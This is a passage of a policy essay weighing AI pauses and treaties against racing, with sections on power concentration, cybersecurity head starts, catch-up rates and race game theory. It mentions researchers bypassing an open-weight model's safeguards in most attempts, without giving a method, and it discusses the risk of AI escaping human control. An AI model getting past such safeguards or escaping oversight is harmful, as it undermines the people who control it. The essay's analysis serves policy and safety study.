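Another of their examples shows how restraint could fail. The United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, but that holding back carries a 20 per cent risk of China building it, which American leaders regard as equally disastrous. They therefore go ahead. Inspections could change this decision by bringing the perceived chance of a Chinese project below 10 per cent, even if they could not rule one out.

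This argument is weakest in assuming that governments agree on the danger. Carlsmith notes that a government that does not believe loss of control is a real risk may race regardless of what others do and refuse to join any agreement. Others could then stop it only by economic pressure or force, which would again require a powerful enforcer. Convincing governments that the danger is real would make them more likely to sign a treaty and would also reduce the coercion it needs.

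### Government discretion and company advantage in 2026

The United States showed in 2026 how much control a government can exercise over AI without a treaty. An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which were available again on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) reports that officials would not disclose how the framework operates.

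A company that does not know the rules cannot easily tell how to keep its models on sale. Officials could use that uncertainty to reward friends or punish critics, although the withdrawal alone is not evidence that they did. The withdrawal lasted 19 days and concerned one country's power over its own company, so it is weak evidence about an international authority. It does show that developers would not necessarily be free in the absence of formal restraint. A licensing law with published standards and a right of appeal might give officials less discretion than they had in June.

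Private agreements to slow down raise a different problem, because the companies making them may profit. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law to allow safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work need not wait for one (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026).

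The lawsuit alleges that the companies made an agreement but does not establish that they did. Customers still have a legitimate interest, since rivals who jointly hold back better products can spend less and charge more. If the courts rule that companies may not coordinate a slowdown, governments would have to impose one, which would move power from the companies to the state. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

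Amodei's plan for a slowdown combines outside evaluators at every leading company, common rules for developers in democracies, and coordination with China. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, which already does the kinds of testing it wants to make compulsory. He also doubts that the evaluators would be independent, because they would either earn far less than the company's staff and eventually apply for jobs there, or depend on funders with a stake in the company's success. He says bank supervisors can do similar work because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines.

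A month later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to that of its own staff. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. This addresses part of Karpf's criticism, but the access still depends on the company's consent.

A rule that benefits Anthropic may still be a good rule, since the most careful company should find safety rules easiest to follow. A rule's effect on competition depends on its design. Expensive tests for every new model favour large companies, which can afford them. A fixed ceiling on capability may favour smaller companies, because they can catch up while the leaders have to stop at the ceiling. Karpf proposes stronger government enforcement, which would reduce the companies' influence but give officials more of the discretion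 they exercised in June.

### Which effect is larger

The comparison depends most on whether a small lead in AI can grow into overwhelming power. If it can, an unrestricted race could give one government or company control of the world. If rivals can catch up within months, a race leaves power fairly widely spread, and a treaty's enforcers become the greater threat. The table compares three policies under each assumption.

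| Policy | A lead becomes overwhelming | Rivals catch up quickly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrestricted race | The winner, and the few people who control its AI, could dominate everyone | Several developers keep one another in check |
| Temporary halt for everyone, policed through chips | Nobody has superintelligence, but inspectors gain power over data centres | Inspectors gain the same power, with less concentration to prevent |
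| One approved project | Its managers could dominate everyone | The treaty creates a monopoly that would not otherwise exist |

A temporary halt compares well with a race if a lead would be decisive, and it restricts freedom relatively little if a lead would not be. A single approved project is much harder to defend on these grounds because it gives its managers the same power that the winner of a race would have and removes the competitors who might have caught up. It could still be better than a race if its managers answered to many countries and the race's winner would answer to none. Sunset clauses and divided oversight would help, but only if members could enforce them against the project.

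The length of a pause also matters, partly because a long one may require surveillance of research. A pause could give countries time to adapt their laws and institutions to powerful AI, but it could also give an existing government time to use the AI it already has to weaken courts and elections. Carlsmith points out that technical knowledge about safety is unlikely to get worse during a pause, whereas the concentration of power easily could. Democracies might also lose their lead over authoritarian states.

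He does not reach a verdict on the net effect, and the evidence does not support a general one. A universal pause of a few years, enforced through chips, looks less dangerous in this respect than a race for a decisive advantage. A ban lasting decades, or a treaty that allows only one project, could easily be worse. Whoever controlled the only permitted systems would also decide who could use them to defend against hackers and disease.

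## Defensive technology lost to restraint

An AI system that finds software flaws can help engineers repair them and criminals exploit them. Similarly, a model that predicts how a virus will mutate could help laboratories design vaccines or weapons. Limiting such systems hinders both defenders and attackers, and it does net harm when it delays defenders more.

Restraint can delay defenders more than attackers, because defenders obey the restrictions. A hospital will not use an illegal model to check its network, but a ransomware gang will use one to break in. Restraint can also have the opposite effect, because most criminals use tools that other people built. A company that keeps a model's weights private can let selected defenders use the model while making it harder for criminals to get.

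### Two lead times

How well defenders do depends on how long they have a capability before attackers get it (the head start) and how long they need to turn it into working protection (the deployment time).

> Period of exposure = deployment time − head start

If the result is zero or negative, the protection is in place before attackers can strike. A limit that delays defenders by *d* months and attackers by *a* months changes the defenders' head start by *a* − *d* months. The head start shrinks if *d* is larger than *a*, but this does no harm if defenders had enough time to spare. If the two delays are equal, the exposure lasts as long as before but begins later.

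Suppose defenders have a six-month head start. A browser company that can find, repair and distribute fixes for its flaws in three months finishes with three months to spare. A power company that needs five years to replace its old control equipment, working at a steady rate, will have replaced only a tenth of it when attackers catch up. The last device will be exposed for 54 months, and the average device for about 24.

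| Situation | Browser | Last power device | Average power device |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six-month head start | Not exposed | 54 months | 24 months |
| A limit delays only defenders, by four months | 1 month | 58 months | 28 months |
| A limit delays only attackers, by six months | Not exposed | 48 months | 19 months |
| No limit, but replacement takes half as long | Not exposed | 24 months | 10 months |

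The limit on defenders makes the browser unsafe, but the power equipment is unsafe in every row. Doubling the head start reduces the average device's exposure by 20 per cent, while replacing the equipment twice as fast reduces it by 60 per cent. For systems that are slow to replace, the speed of installing new hardware matters more than who gets the best AI first. In the example, the power company waits until an AI finds a flaw, but it could start replacing equipment earlier.

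### Choosing which technologies come first

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom proposed that societies change the order in which technologies arrive by slowing down dangerous ones and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. He called this differential technological development. For advanced nanotechnology, he wanted defence systems in place before many independent powers had offensive ones, because a technology that many people share is extremely hard to contain. In biology, he wanted faster work on vaccines, drugs and sensors, and slower work on biological weapons.

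Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues developed this into a principle for governments and research funders in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They argue that funders should consider how technologies affect one another's risks instead of judging each in isolation. They distinguish three kinds of technology that reduce risk:

- Safety technologies make a risky technology less dangerous, as when a developer trains a model to refuse requests for malicious software.
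- Defensive technologies protect people from it, like a program that blocks malicious software whoever wrote it.
- Substitutes do the same job with less risk. A narrow model for designing proteins might replace a general one that could also plan an attack.

A compute cap that treats all large training runs alike would not distinguish defensive technologies from offensive ones. A rule that did would require regulators to classify technologies in advance, which is hardest for the tools that matter most here. A model that finds software flaws, for example, can be used for defense or attack, depending on who runs it. Differential development (advancing defensive technologies ahead of dangerous ones) works better for technologies such as air filters, which are of little use to an attacker.

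In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a related proposal to speed up technologies that favour defence without putting anyone in charge of everyone else. He calls it "d/acc", for defensive acceleration, though the "d" also stands for decentralisation, democracy and differential. His examples include resilient infrastructure, secure software, tools for checking misinformation, and protection against disease through air filtering and early detection. Clean indoor air would make an airborne pandemic harder to start, regardless of who had the best biological AI model.

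Buterin shares the worry that a single approved AI project would hold too much power. In nine polls of his Twitter followers, majorities said they would rather delay highly advanced AI by ten years than let one group monopolise it. His followers are not a representative sample, but the polls suggest that even an audience interested in new technology may accept delay more readily than monopoly.

Buterin also supports restraint in an emergency. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he considers what to do if superintelligence arrives before the defences are ready. He would first make users, deployers and developers liable for harm. If that seemed too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI chips would stop working unless they received three signatures every week from international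 bodies. The signatures would work for all chips or none, so the signatories could not shut down a rival's data centres while running their own.

This design partly addresses Carlsmith's worry about enforcers who keep the technology for themselves. It would still take computing power away from defenders, and anyone with a hidden stock of older chips could keep using them. Buterin differs from supporters of an AI treaty mainly over when to use restraint and who should control it. He would use it as a last resort, to buy time for defences that people should already be building.

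### The head start in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity provides the best evidence on how long a head start lasts. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without human help. The company gave access only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

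Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs that April, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". A rule that prevented anyone from training Mythos Preview would have left many of those bugs in place.

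Defenders' head start with Mythos Preview lasted less than five months before anyone could download a rival. In August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model with similar abilities, and delayed publishing its weights for only two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, used simple techniques to get past those safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's own protected models.

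Several groups have measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cybersecurity. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the underlying scores on Epoch's cybersecurity index. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 160, between closed models from March (157) and April (162). Mythos Preview scored 165, and the best closed models in October scored 171.

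Government testers found similar gaps. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that an open model released in June matched the cybersecurity skills of a closed one released in February.

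The gap in general ability may be smaller. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind as of 3 December. The model's weights came out after Epoch's estimate, so some of the difference may reflect progress since October.

These gaps are only a rough measure of the defenders' head start. A small company outside Project Glasswing could not use Mythos Preview while the selected defenders repaired their software. Criminals might also trick a closed model into helping them, and a foreign intelligence service might have a strong model that it never published. For many defenders, the real head start is probably shorter than six months.

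### When a repair helps the attacker

Defenders can also lose their head start by publishing a fix. It shows attackers where the flaw was, and anyone who has not yet installed it remains exposed. This was less dangerous before AI because few people had the expertise to work out an attack from a fix. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the organisation usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix, to protect people who update slowly.

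*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch's test of whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this interval. The researchers gave the model fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. It produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at a computing cost of about $1,000 each. Similar attempts against Google's Chrome failed, although the researchers spent around $100,000 on them.

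The setup for the Firefox experiments cost far more than $1,000, and the latest attacks also needed a separate flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. Even so, the experiments show that a six-month lead in AI does not guarantee a six-month lead on any particular bug. Once a fix is public, attackers may need less than two days to exploit the bug, while Firefox and Chrome send out updates every week. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and then shipping them faster. Neither measure requires slowing AI development, and both would still help if a treaty slowed it.

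### Moonshot's removal of hacking material

A developer can also try to publish a model that is generally useful but worse at cyberattacks. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It removed cybersecurity data from both the text the model learned from and the exercises used to train it further, while keeping general programming skills. The company said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

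Moonshot tested how well the models could find and exploit real software flaws. A version trained with the material left in solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 per cent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Removing the material prevented about a sixth of the increase that would otherwise have occurred. General programming skill probably accounts for much of the rest, since understanding code well also helps in finding its flaws.

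AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the filtered model still matched a closed Anthropic model from June on three simulated networks. Constantin reports that a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7 per cent on the same test, so Moonshot's cuts also did little to limit what attackers could download. A filtering rule for all open-weight developers would avoid that problem, but by Moonshot's figures it would remove only a small part of the danger.

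Filtering also hinders defenders, because finding a flaw is the first step in repairing it. Moonshot itself argues that open models help organisations inspect their own software, including older systems that get little attention. In October China proposed export controls that partly separate offensive from defensive uses. The draft would ban the export of AI technology for generating malicious software, but only restrict the export of tools that help find vulnerabilities. The ban would do little harm to defenders, but the restrictions could deprive foreign security teams of useful tools.

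### An attack on encryption found early

Finding an attack can help defenders even when they have no fix ready, provided attackers cannot use the attack yet. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results found by an internal Claude model. Lattice systems hide a secret in a problem about grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Governments are adopting them because they are meant to resist a large quantum computer, which could break much of the encryption that now protects the internet.

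The Record reported in *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026) that three of the papers support the security of some lattice systems and the fourth describes a new attack. The attack is a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems with extra mathematical structure. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, which means the attacker's work grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, but much more slowly than cryptographers would like.

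In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, November 2026), a panel of cryptographers found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards for exchanging keys and signing data. The panel expects the attack to improve, but advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards. The US standards agency said on 3 December that it remained confident in both standards.

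The two lead times favour defenders in this case. An attacker would need both a better version of the algorithm and a large quantum computer, while cryptographers can start looking for safer designs now. If a compute cap had prevented Anthropic from building the internal model, cryptographers might have learned of the weakness years later, after many more organisations had installed lattice systems, or they might have learned of it from an attacker.

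An earlier discovery had the same advantage. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, but affects no system in use. Anthropic says it told HAWK's designers in June, before publishing in July.

Nobody knows how long the head start on encryption will last. Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* traces estimates of the quantum computer needed to break RSA-2048, a common form of encryption. Several years ago experts thought it would need tens of millions of physical qubits, its basic units. The estimate had fallen to 100,000 by February 2026 and has since dropped to 10,000. Organisations therefore cannot safely keep the old encryption while they wait for certainty about lattices.

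Protecting secrets requires an even longer head start than protecting most systems, because an attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them once a quantum computer can break the encryption. The cryptographer Michele Mosca calculates the head start by adding the time needed to replace the encryption to the time the data must stay secret. If replacement takes five years and medical records must stay private for another ten, the owner needs to start at least 15 years before the attack becomes possible.

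That same week, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that separate, unpublished discoveries about encryption already in use had led US officials to urge a faster switch to new standards, although the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, December 2026). Keeping the details private may give defenders more time, because publishing an attack on a system in use could let attackers start work at once.

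### Whether openness helps defenders

Supporters of open models argue that restricted access protects only the organisations a company selects. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai made this case when it launched GLM-5.3, arguing that smaller security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced defensive tools. Open-source developers often maintain code that large companies depend on, so leaving them out weakens everyone's protection.

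In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert revisits his claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. He had pointed out that more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, there was little public sign of greater harm. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed in October, along with reports of overstretched emergency teams. Lambert still thinks society will manage, but he is now nervous and expects an expensive change in how companies maintain software.

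Neither the quiet month nor the wave of disclosures is conclusive. Attackers may take longer than a month to organise, and victims do not always know or say that someone has broken in. A disclosure can mean that a defender found the flaw first. The better test is whether organisations can act on what they learn. A software developer writing as jyn argues in *a year to fix security* that AI can now find and write fixes faster than people can, and that the hard part is getting them installed.

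Open AI models plausibly help secure a browser that updates itself every week, because more people can look for flaws and most users get the repairs quickly. They help much less with security cameras, door controls and heating systems in large buildings. A specialist quoted in SecureWorld's *Alert* expects cheap offensive AI to hit such equipment hardest, because owners often do not know which devices they have and rarely update them. The owner of a ten-year-old camera system can use an open model to find exactly what is wrong with it, but the manufacturer may have gone out of business. In that case the owner has to replace or disconnect the cameras, while a burglar with the same information can exploit the flaws immediately.

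The case for openness is weaker in biology. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days, but no regulator authorised a fully tested COVID-19 vaccine until December. Most of that time went on testing and manufacturing, so an AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved very little of it. Defenders also cannot begin a vaccine against an engineered virus until they identify it, which gives an attacker who prepares in secret a head start.

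AI might eventually shorten trials or produce drugs that work against whole families of viruses, and a broad limit on biological AI would delay these too. But publishing a model that can design dangerous viruses would help an attacker immediately, and nobody can recall its weights once others have copied them. Governments can restrict that particular ability while paying for masks, air filters and early detection, which work against many diseases and do not require advanced AI.

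Loss of control is harder still, because nobody has a reliable protection against it yet. A longer head start would help only if researchers used the time to invent one. More capable AI might help them, but it would also bring the danger closer.

A cap on future models would leave defenders with the tools they already have. If everyone complied, attackers would not get stronger AI either, and the power company in the example could finish replacing its equipment before the next threats arrived. Defenders would miss discoveries like the lattice attack, though an exemption for defensive research could allow some of them if the exempted models did not leak.

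If some developers ignored the cap, attackers might get the next generation of models before defenders did. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reports that by June the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand no longer thought it possible to keep offensive AI away from malicious users. If they are right, a cap that only law-abiding developers followed would leave a hospital defending itself with an older model than its attackers were using.

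## Development that moves elsewhere or builds up during a pause

A hospital with an outdated model is one victim of a cap that only some developers obey. The developers who ignore it may also take the lead in AI, and they are unlikely to be the most careful ones. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Eleven of them work through three mechanisms:

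- Development moves to places where people take less care or where outsiders cannot see it.
- Chips and know-how build up, so capability jumps when the pause ends.
- A badly timed or badly designed pause turns people against later safety measures.

The other three are longer exposure to existing dangers, an enforcement body with too much power, and a pause that becomes permanent.

### Where the work would go

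Work that a treaty forbids could continue in states that haven't signed it, in secret programmes run by states that have, or in the armed forces. Bostrom warns that an exemption for national security would push AI development from civilian companies into military programmes, which may put more effort into destructive uses, face less democratic oversight and do worse safety work. Even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause could intensify competition between states by drawing attention to AI's strategic importance.

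Relocation may cancel only part of a pause's benefit. For example, if a cap stopped 90 per cent of dangerous projects and secrecy made the rest three times as dangerous, total danger would fall by 70 per cent. It would rise only if the remaining projects became more than ten times as dangerous. But this calculation assumes that the dangers of individual projects add up. If the first project to reach superintelligence settles the outcome for everyone, a pause that stops only the careful projects could leave the world worse off.

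How much development moves elsewhere depends on who pauses. When a leading company uses its lead for extra safety work, nothing has to move, and the pause ends when a competitor catches up. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive, though he thinks current leads last only a few months. A government moratorium can last longer but makes a military exemption more likely. An international ban could stop development from moving into military programmes, but without tight enforcement it would continue in the least cooperative states or in covert programmes.

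Carlsmith adds that a race could continue under a treaty that everyone has signed, because research is much harder to police than chips. Each government could expect the other to keep improving its algorithms in secret and do the same, even if both would prefer that neither did.

### How long a paused leader stays ahead

A secret or relocated project would usually have fewer chips than the leaders who paused. How long that protects everyone else depends on how fast methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every *h* months, a project with a fraction *f* of the leader's computing power reaches the leader's level after:

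> Months to catch up = *h* × log₂(1 ÷ *f*)

A project with a tenth of the leader's computing power needs 3.3 halvings, and one with a hundredth needs 6.6. Carlsmith's eight-month halving time comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 analysis of 231 models that gives a likely range of 5 to 14 months. Its data end in 2023, and it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

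Estimates of efficiency gains are higher when they include later stages of training. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) inferred a 3.5-fold gain each year from the length of the tasks that models can complete. At that rate, the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every 6.6 months. Part of the calculation relies on only two families of models.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that favours an international halt, gives much higher rates of algorithmic progress. For each level of ability, its author took the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, and measured how fast the compute needed fell. The median result was a 16-fold fall each year, or halving every 2.9 months. An average across levels, weighted by the author's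 judgement, was 60-fold, or halving every two months.

| Computing power needed halves every | Rival with 10% catches up in | Rival with 1% catches up in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 months (slow end of the 2024 range) | 47 months | 93 months |
| 8 months (central 2024 estimate) | 27 months | 53 months |
| 6.6 months (task-length estimate) | 22 months | 44 months |
| 2.9 months (median, 2023–2025 models) | 10 months | 19 months |
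| 2 months (weighted average, same models) | 7 months | 13 months |

The newer figures are uncertain. MIRI forecast a 20-fold gain for the following year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure would lie between 2-fold and 200-fold. A rival with a tenth of the computing power would need about nine months to make up the difference at the 20-fold rate, about five months at the 200-fold rate, and more than three years at the 2-fold rate. The data also leave out closed models whose training compute outsiders cannot estimate well. In the online discussion of the post, the author accepts this weakness but expects that it makes the estimate too low.

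MIRI measured how quickly developers reach a level of capability that someone else has already reached. That is roughly what a treaty's members would need to know, because a rival only has to match a leader that has stopped advancing. Followers can learn from the leader's published research and train on its models' answers. Those shortcuts run out once the rival catches up, so the figures are a much weaker guide to how fast it could then pull ahead. A treaty that relies on a tenfold advantage in chips should probably assume that the advantage will last less than two years, and it could be less than one.

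Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. Estimates from 2025 would not reflect this acceleration. However, Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that even millions of automated researchers could be limited by how well they can divide up their work and recombine the results.

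### Why a pause might slow the followers too

All these estimates come from years in which the largest developers were using far more computing power each year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that this growth, more than the passage of time, may explain most of the measured progress in algorithms. Some innovations help large models much more than small ones, so their benefit appears only as training runs grow. Two of these could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch from an older network design to the transformer, on which today's language models rely, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

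If that is right, freezing the size of training runs would also freeze many of the gains. A secret project with a tenth of the leaders' chips would gain less from each innovation than the headline figures imply. It would also have little computing power left for experiments and fewer new publications to copy. If progress slowed to half its former speed, every time in the table would double, and even the fastest row would give the leaders 13 months against a rival with a tenth of their computing power. However, the evidence covers only pretraining and comes partly from extrapolating small experiments to much larger models.

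Cheaper hardware helps rivals catch up with the leaders. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing power per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, this cuts the time a rival with a tenth of the leader's budget needs to catch up from 25 months to 20. A treaty that stopped chipmakers from improving or selling their products would remove that help, but it would seriously harm everyone who uses chips for other purposes.

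### What builds up while the cap holds

The improvements that help a secret project during a pause are available to everyone when the pause ends. Suppose a treaty freezes the size of training runs for three years but lets research continue, and the computing power needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months. At the end, a run of the permitted size will achieve what would have taken about 23 times as much computing power at the start.

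Chips can also build up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. If companies kept adding chips at that pace during the pause and then used them all at once, they would gain a further factor of 125, or about 2,800 in total.

Normally, the two trends together multiply effective computing power, meaning computing power adjusted for better methods, by about 14 each year. The first training run after the pause would therefore gain about 14 months of normal progress from better methods alone, and the full three years' worth if it also used the extra chips.

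Even then, AI would be no more advanced than if nobody had paused, and safety researchers would have had three more years to work. The harm comes from the sudden jump because, as Bostrom points out, the world would have had no chance to learn from weaker systems before the stronger ones appeared. A cap on training alone leaves most of this overhang in place, so a treaty should also limit the stock of chips or release it gradually.

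His extreme case is a pause that lasts until people can build superintelligence on consumer hardware, which nobody could police. A group with a thousandth of the leader's computing power would need 80 months to match it if the computing power required halved every eight months, but only 20 months if it halved every two. A long pause is therefore much riskier if the faster estimates are right, unless it also slows research.

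### When holding back is the better choice

Whether rivals would exploit a pause depends partly on how much they value building superintelligence first. Carlsmith imagines two countries that could each build it. The chance of human extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds it first, 60 per cent if the rival does, and 10 per cent if both hold back.

Let extinction be worth 0 to you, a surviving world that your country leads be worth 1, and a surviving world in which both countries share power be worth *s*. If the rival holds back, racing gives you a 50 per cent chance of the world you lead, which is worth 0.5. Holding back gives you a 90 per cent chance of the shared world. You should therefore hold back when:

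> 0.9 × *s* > 0.5, or *s* > 0.56

If the rival races, you should race too, because losing to it means both a higher risk of extinction and a world you like less. The example also assumes that if both race, each has an even chance of finishing first, and that the shared world is worth the average of the world you lead and the world the rival leads. The table gives the value of each choice to you.

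| Value to you of a world the rival leads | Your choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | Hold back | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | Race | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0 | Hold back | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0 | Race | 0.50 | 0.25 |

When a rival-led world is worth 0.4, your best choice is to do whatever the rival does, as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma (also called a stag hunt). When a rival-led world is worth no more than extinction, the game is a prisoner's dilemma: racing is better whatever the rival does, although both countries would do better if both held back. The trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma when the value of a rival-led world falls below about 0.11.

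The two games call for different treaties. In a stag hunt, each side will hold back if it is confident enough that the other is doing the same, and good inspections might provide that confidence. With the values above, each side would have to be at least 57 per cent confident, far more than the 11 per cent in Katzke and Futerman's example. In a prisoner's dilemma, neither side would hold back even if it were certain that the other was doing so, so the treaty would need penalties.

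Governments that think AI is fairly safe will see little reason to hold back in either case. If racing carried a 5 per cent risk of extinction and mutual restraint a 1 per cent risk, the shared world would have to be worth more than 0.96 for restraint to be the better choice. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, uses simple games to make the general point that everyone wants to build when disaster is very unlikely, and nobody does when it is nearly certain, because the winner dies too.

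Grace also found a case where slowing down is best even though the rival races as fast as it can. In that model, a country's safety research helps its rival half as much as it helps the country itself. Putting everything into safety reduces the country's chance of finishing first from 50 per cent to zero, but it makes the likely winner much safer. The result holds even if an unsafe system has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, though it assumes that a rival in a hurry will use other people's safety research. Grace considers these models flawed but better than the intuitions that make racing look obviously right.

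### Whether restraint cedes ground to authoritarian states

Many American officials oppose a pause because they place a low value on a world led by a rival. In June 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said the country would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*).

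Amodei wants AI to slow down but shares the concern. He thinks Chinese developers would take safety risks that American companies avoid, and that even if they escaped disaster, they could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones. He therefore argues that democracies should slow down only by the length of their lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. His company competes with Chinese developers, so it also has a commercial interest in this view.

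Carlsmith thinks advocates of restraint have been too quick to dismiss the danger of permanent authoritarian rule. He says a democracy could lose ground by regulating its own companies while a rival does not, or by signing a treaty that gives the rival time to catch up and access to technical secrets. A treaty that froze everyone's progress would avoid both problems, but he doubts that real agreements would fully achieve this.

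In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but calls the claim about Chinese domination "more asserted than demonstrated". Even with a better model, a country needs factories, minerals, energy and trained engineers to produce drones. A lead could also be limited to one field or disappear with the next release. Bauschard finds it odd that Amodei fears AI could escape human control yet assumes a Chinese system would remain a weapon that China controls.

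An American lead could also provoke the kind of attack that Katzke and Futerman fear. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that AI would give any country a decisive advantage, partly because that country would also have to protect itself from nuclear retaliation. But believing in such an advantage would be enough to tempt a rival to attack. Patell and Guest note that experts disagree widely about how likely this is.

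These replies weaken the claim that a small Chinese lead would be catastrophic, but they do not show that a large one would be harmless. Amodei's argument about unsafe development does not depend on Chinese military dominance. The size of the loss depends on the type of restraint. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety rules under discussion would cost American developers perhaps 1 or 2 per cent, compared with a tenfold American advantage in computing power. It adds that most people who want a full pause want China to join it.

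If the United States paused for a long time and China did not, the leading Chinese developers could catch up far sooner than the catch-up table implies for a new project with few chips. Chinese open-weight models are already only about three months behind the best public American models on general benchmarks. The real lead is somewhat longer because American companies have stronger models that they have not released. Even so, Amodei's rule allows only a short slowdown unless the lead grows or China slows down too.

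### The rule on remote access to chips

One way to lengthen the lead is to slow the follower. Chinese companies had been using advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. In his September essay, Amodei asked the US government to crack down on this, along with chip sales and smuggling. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*, November 2026).

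Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in the Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). If each release remained as large an advance as before, Moonshot would progress at half its former speed. American companies could then halve their own speed without losing any of their lead. If they stayed at full speed, the lead would grow by about six months each year.

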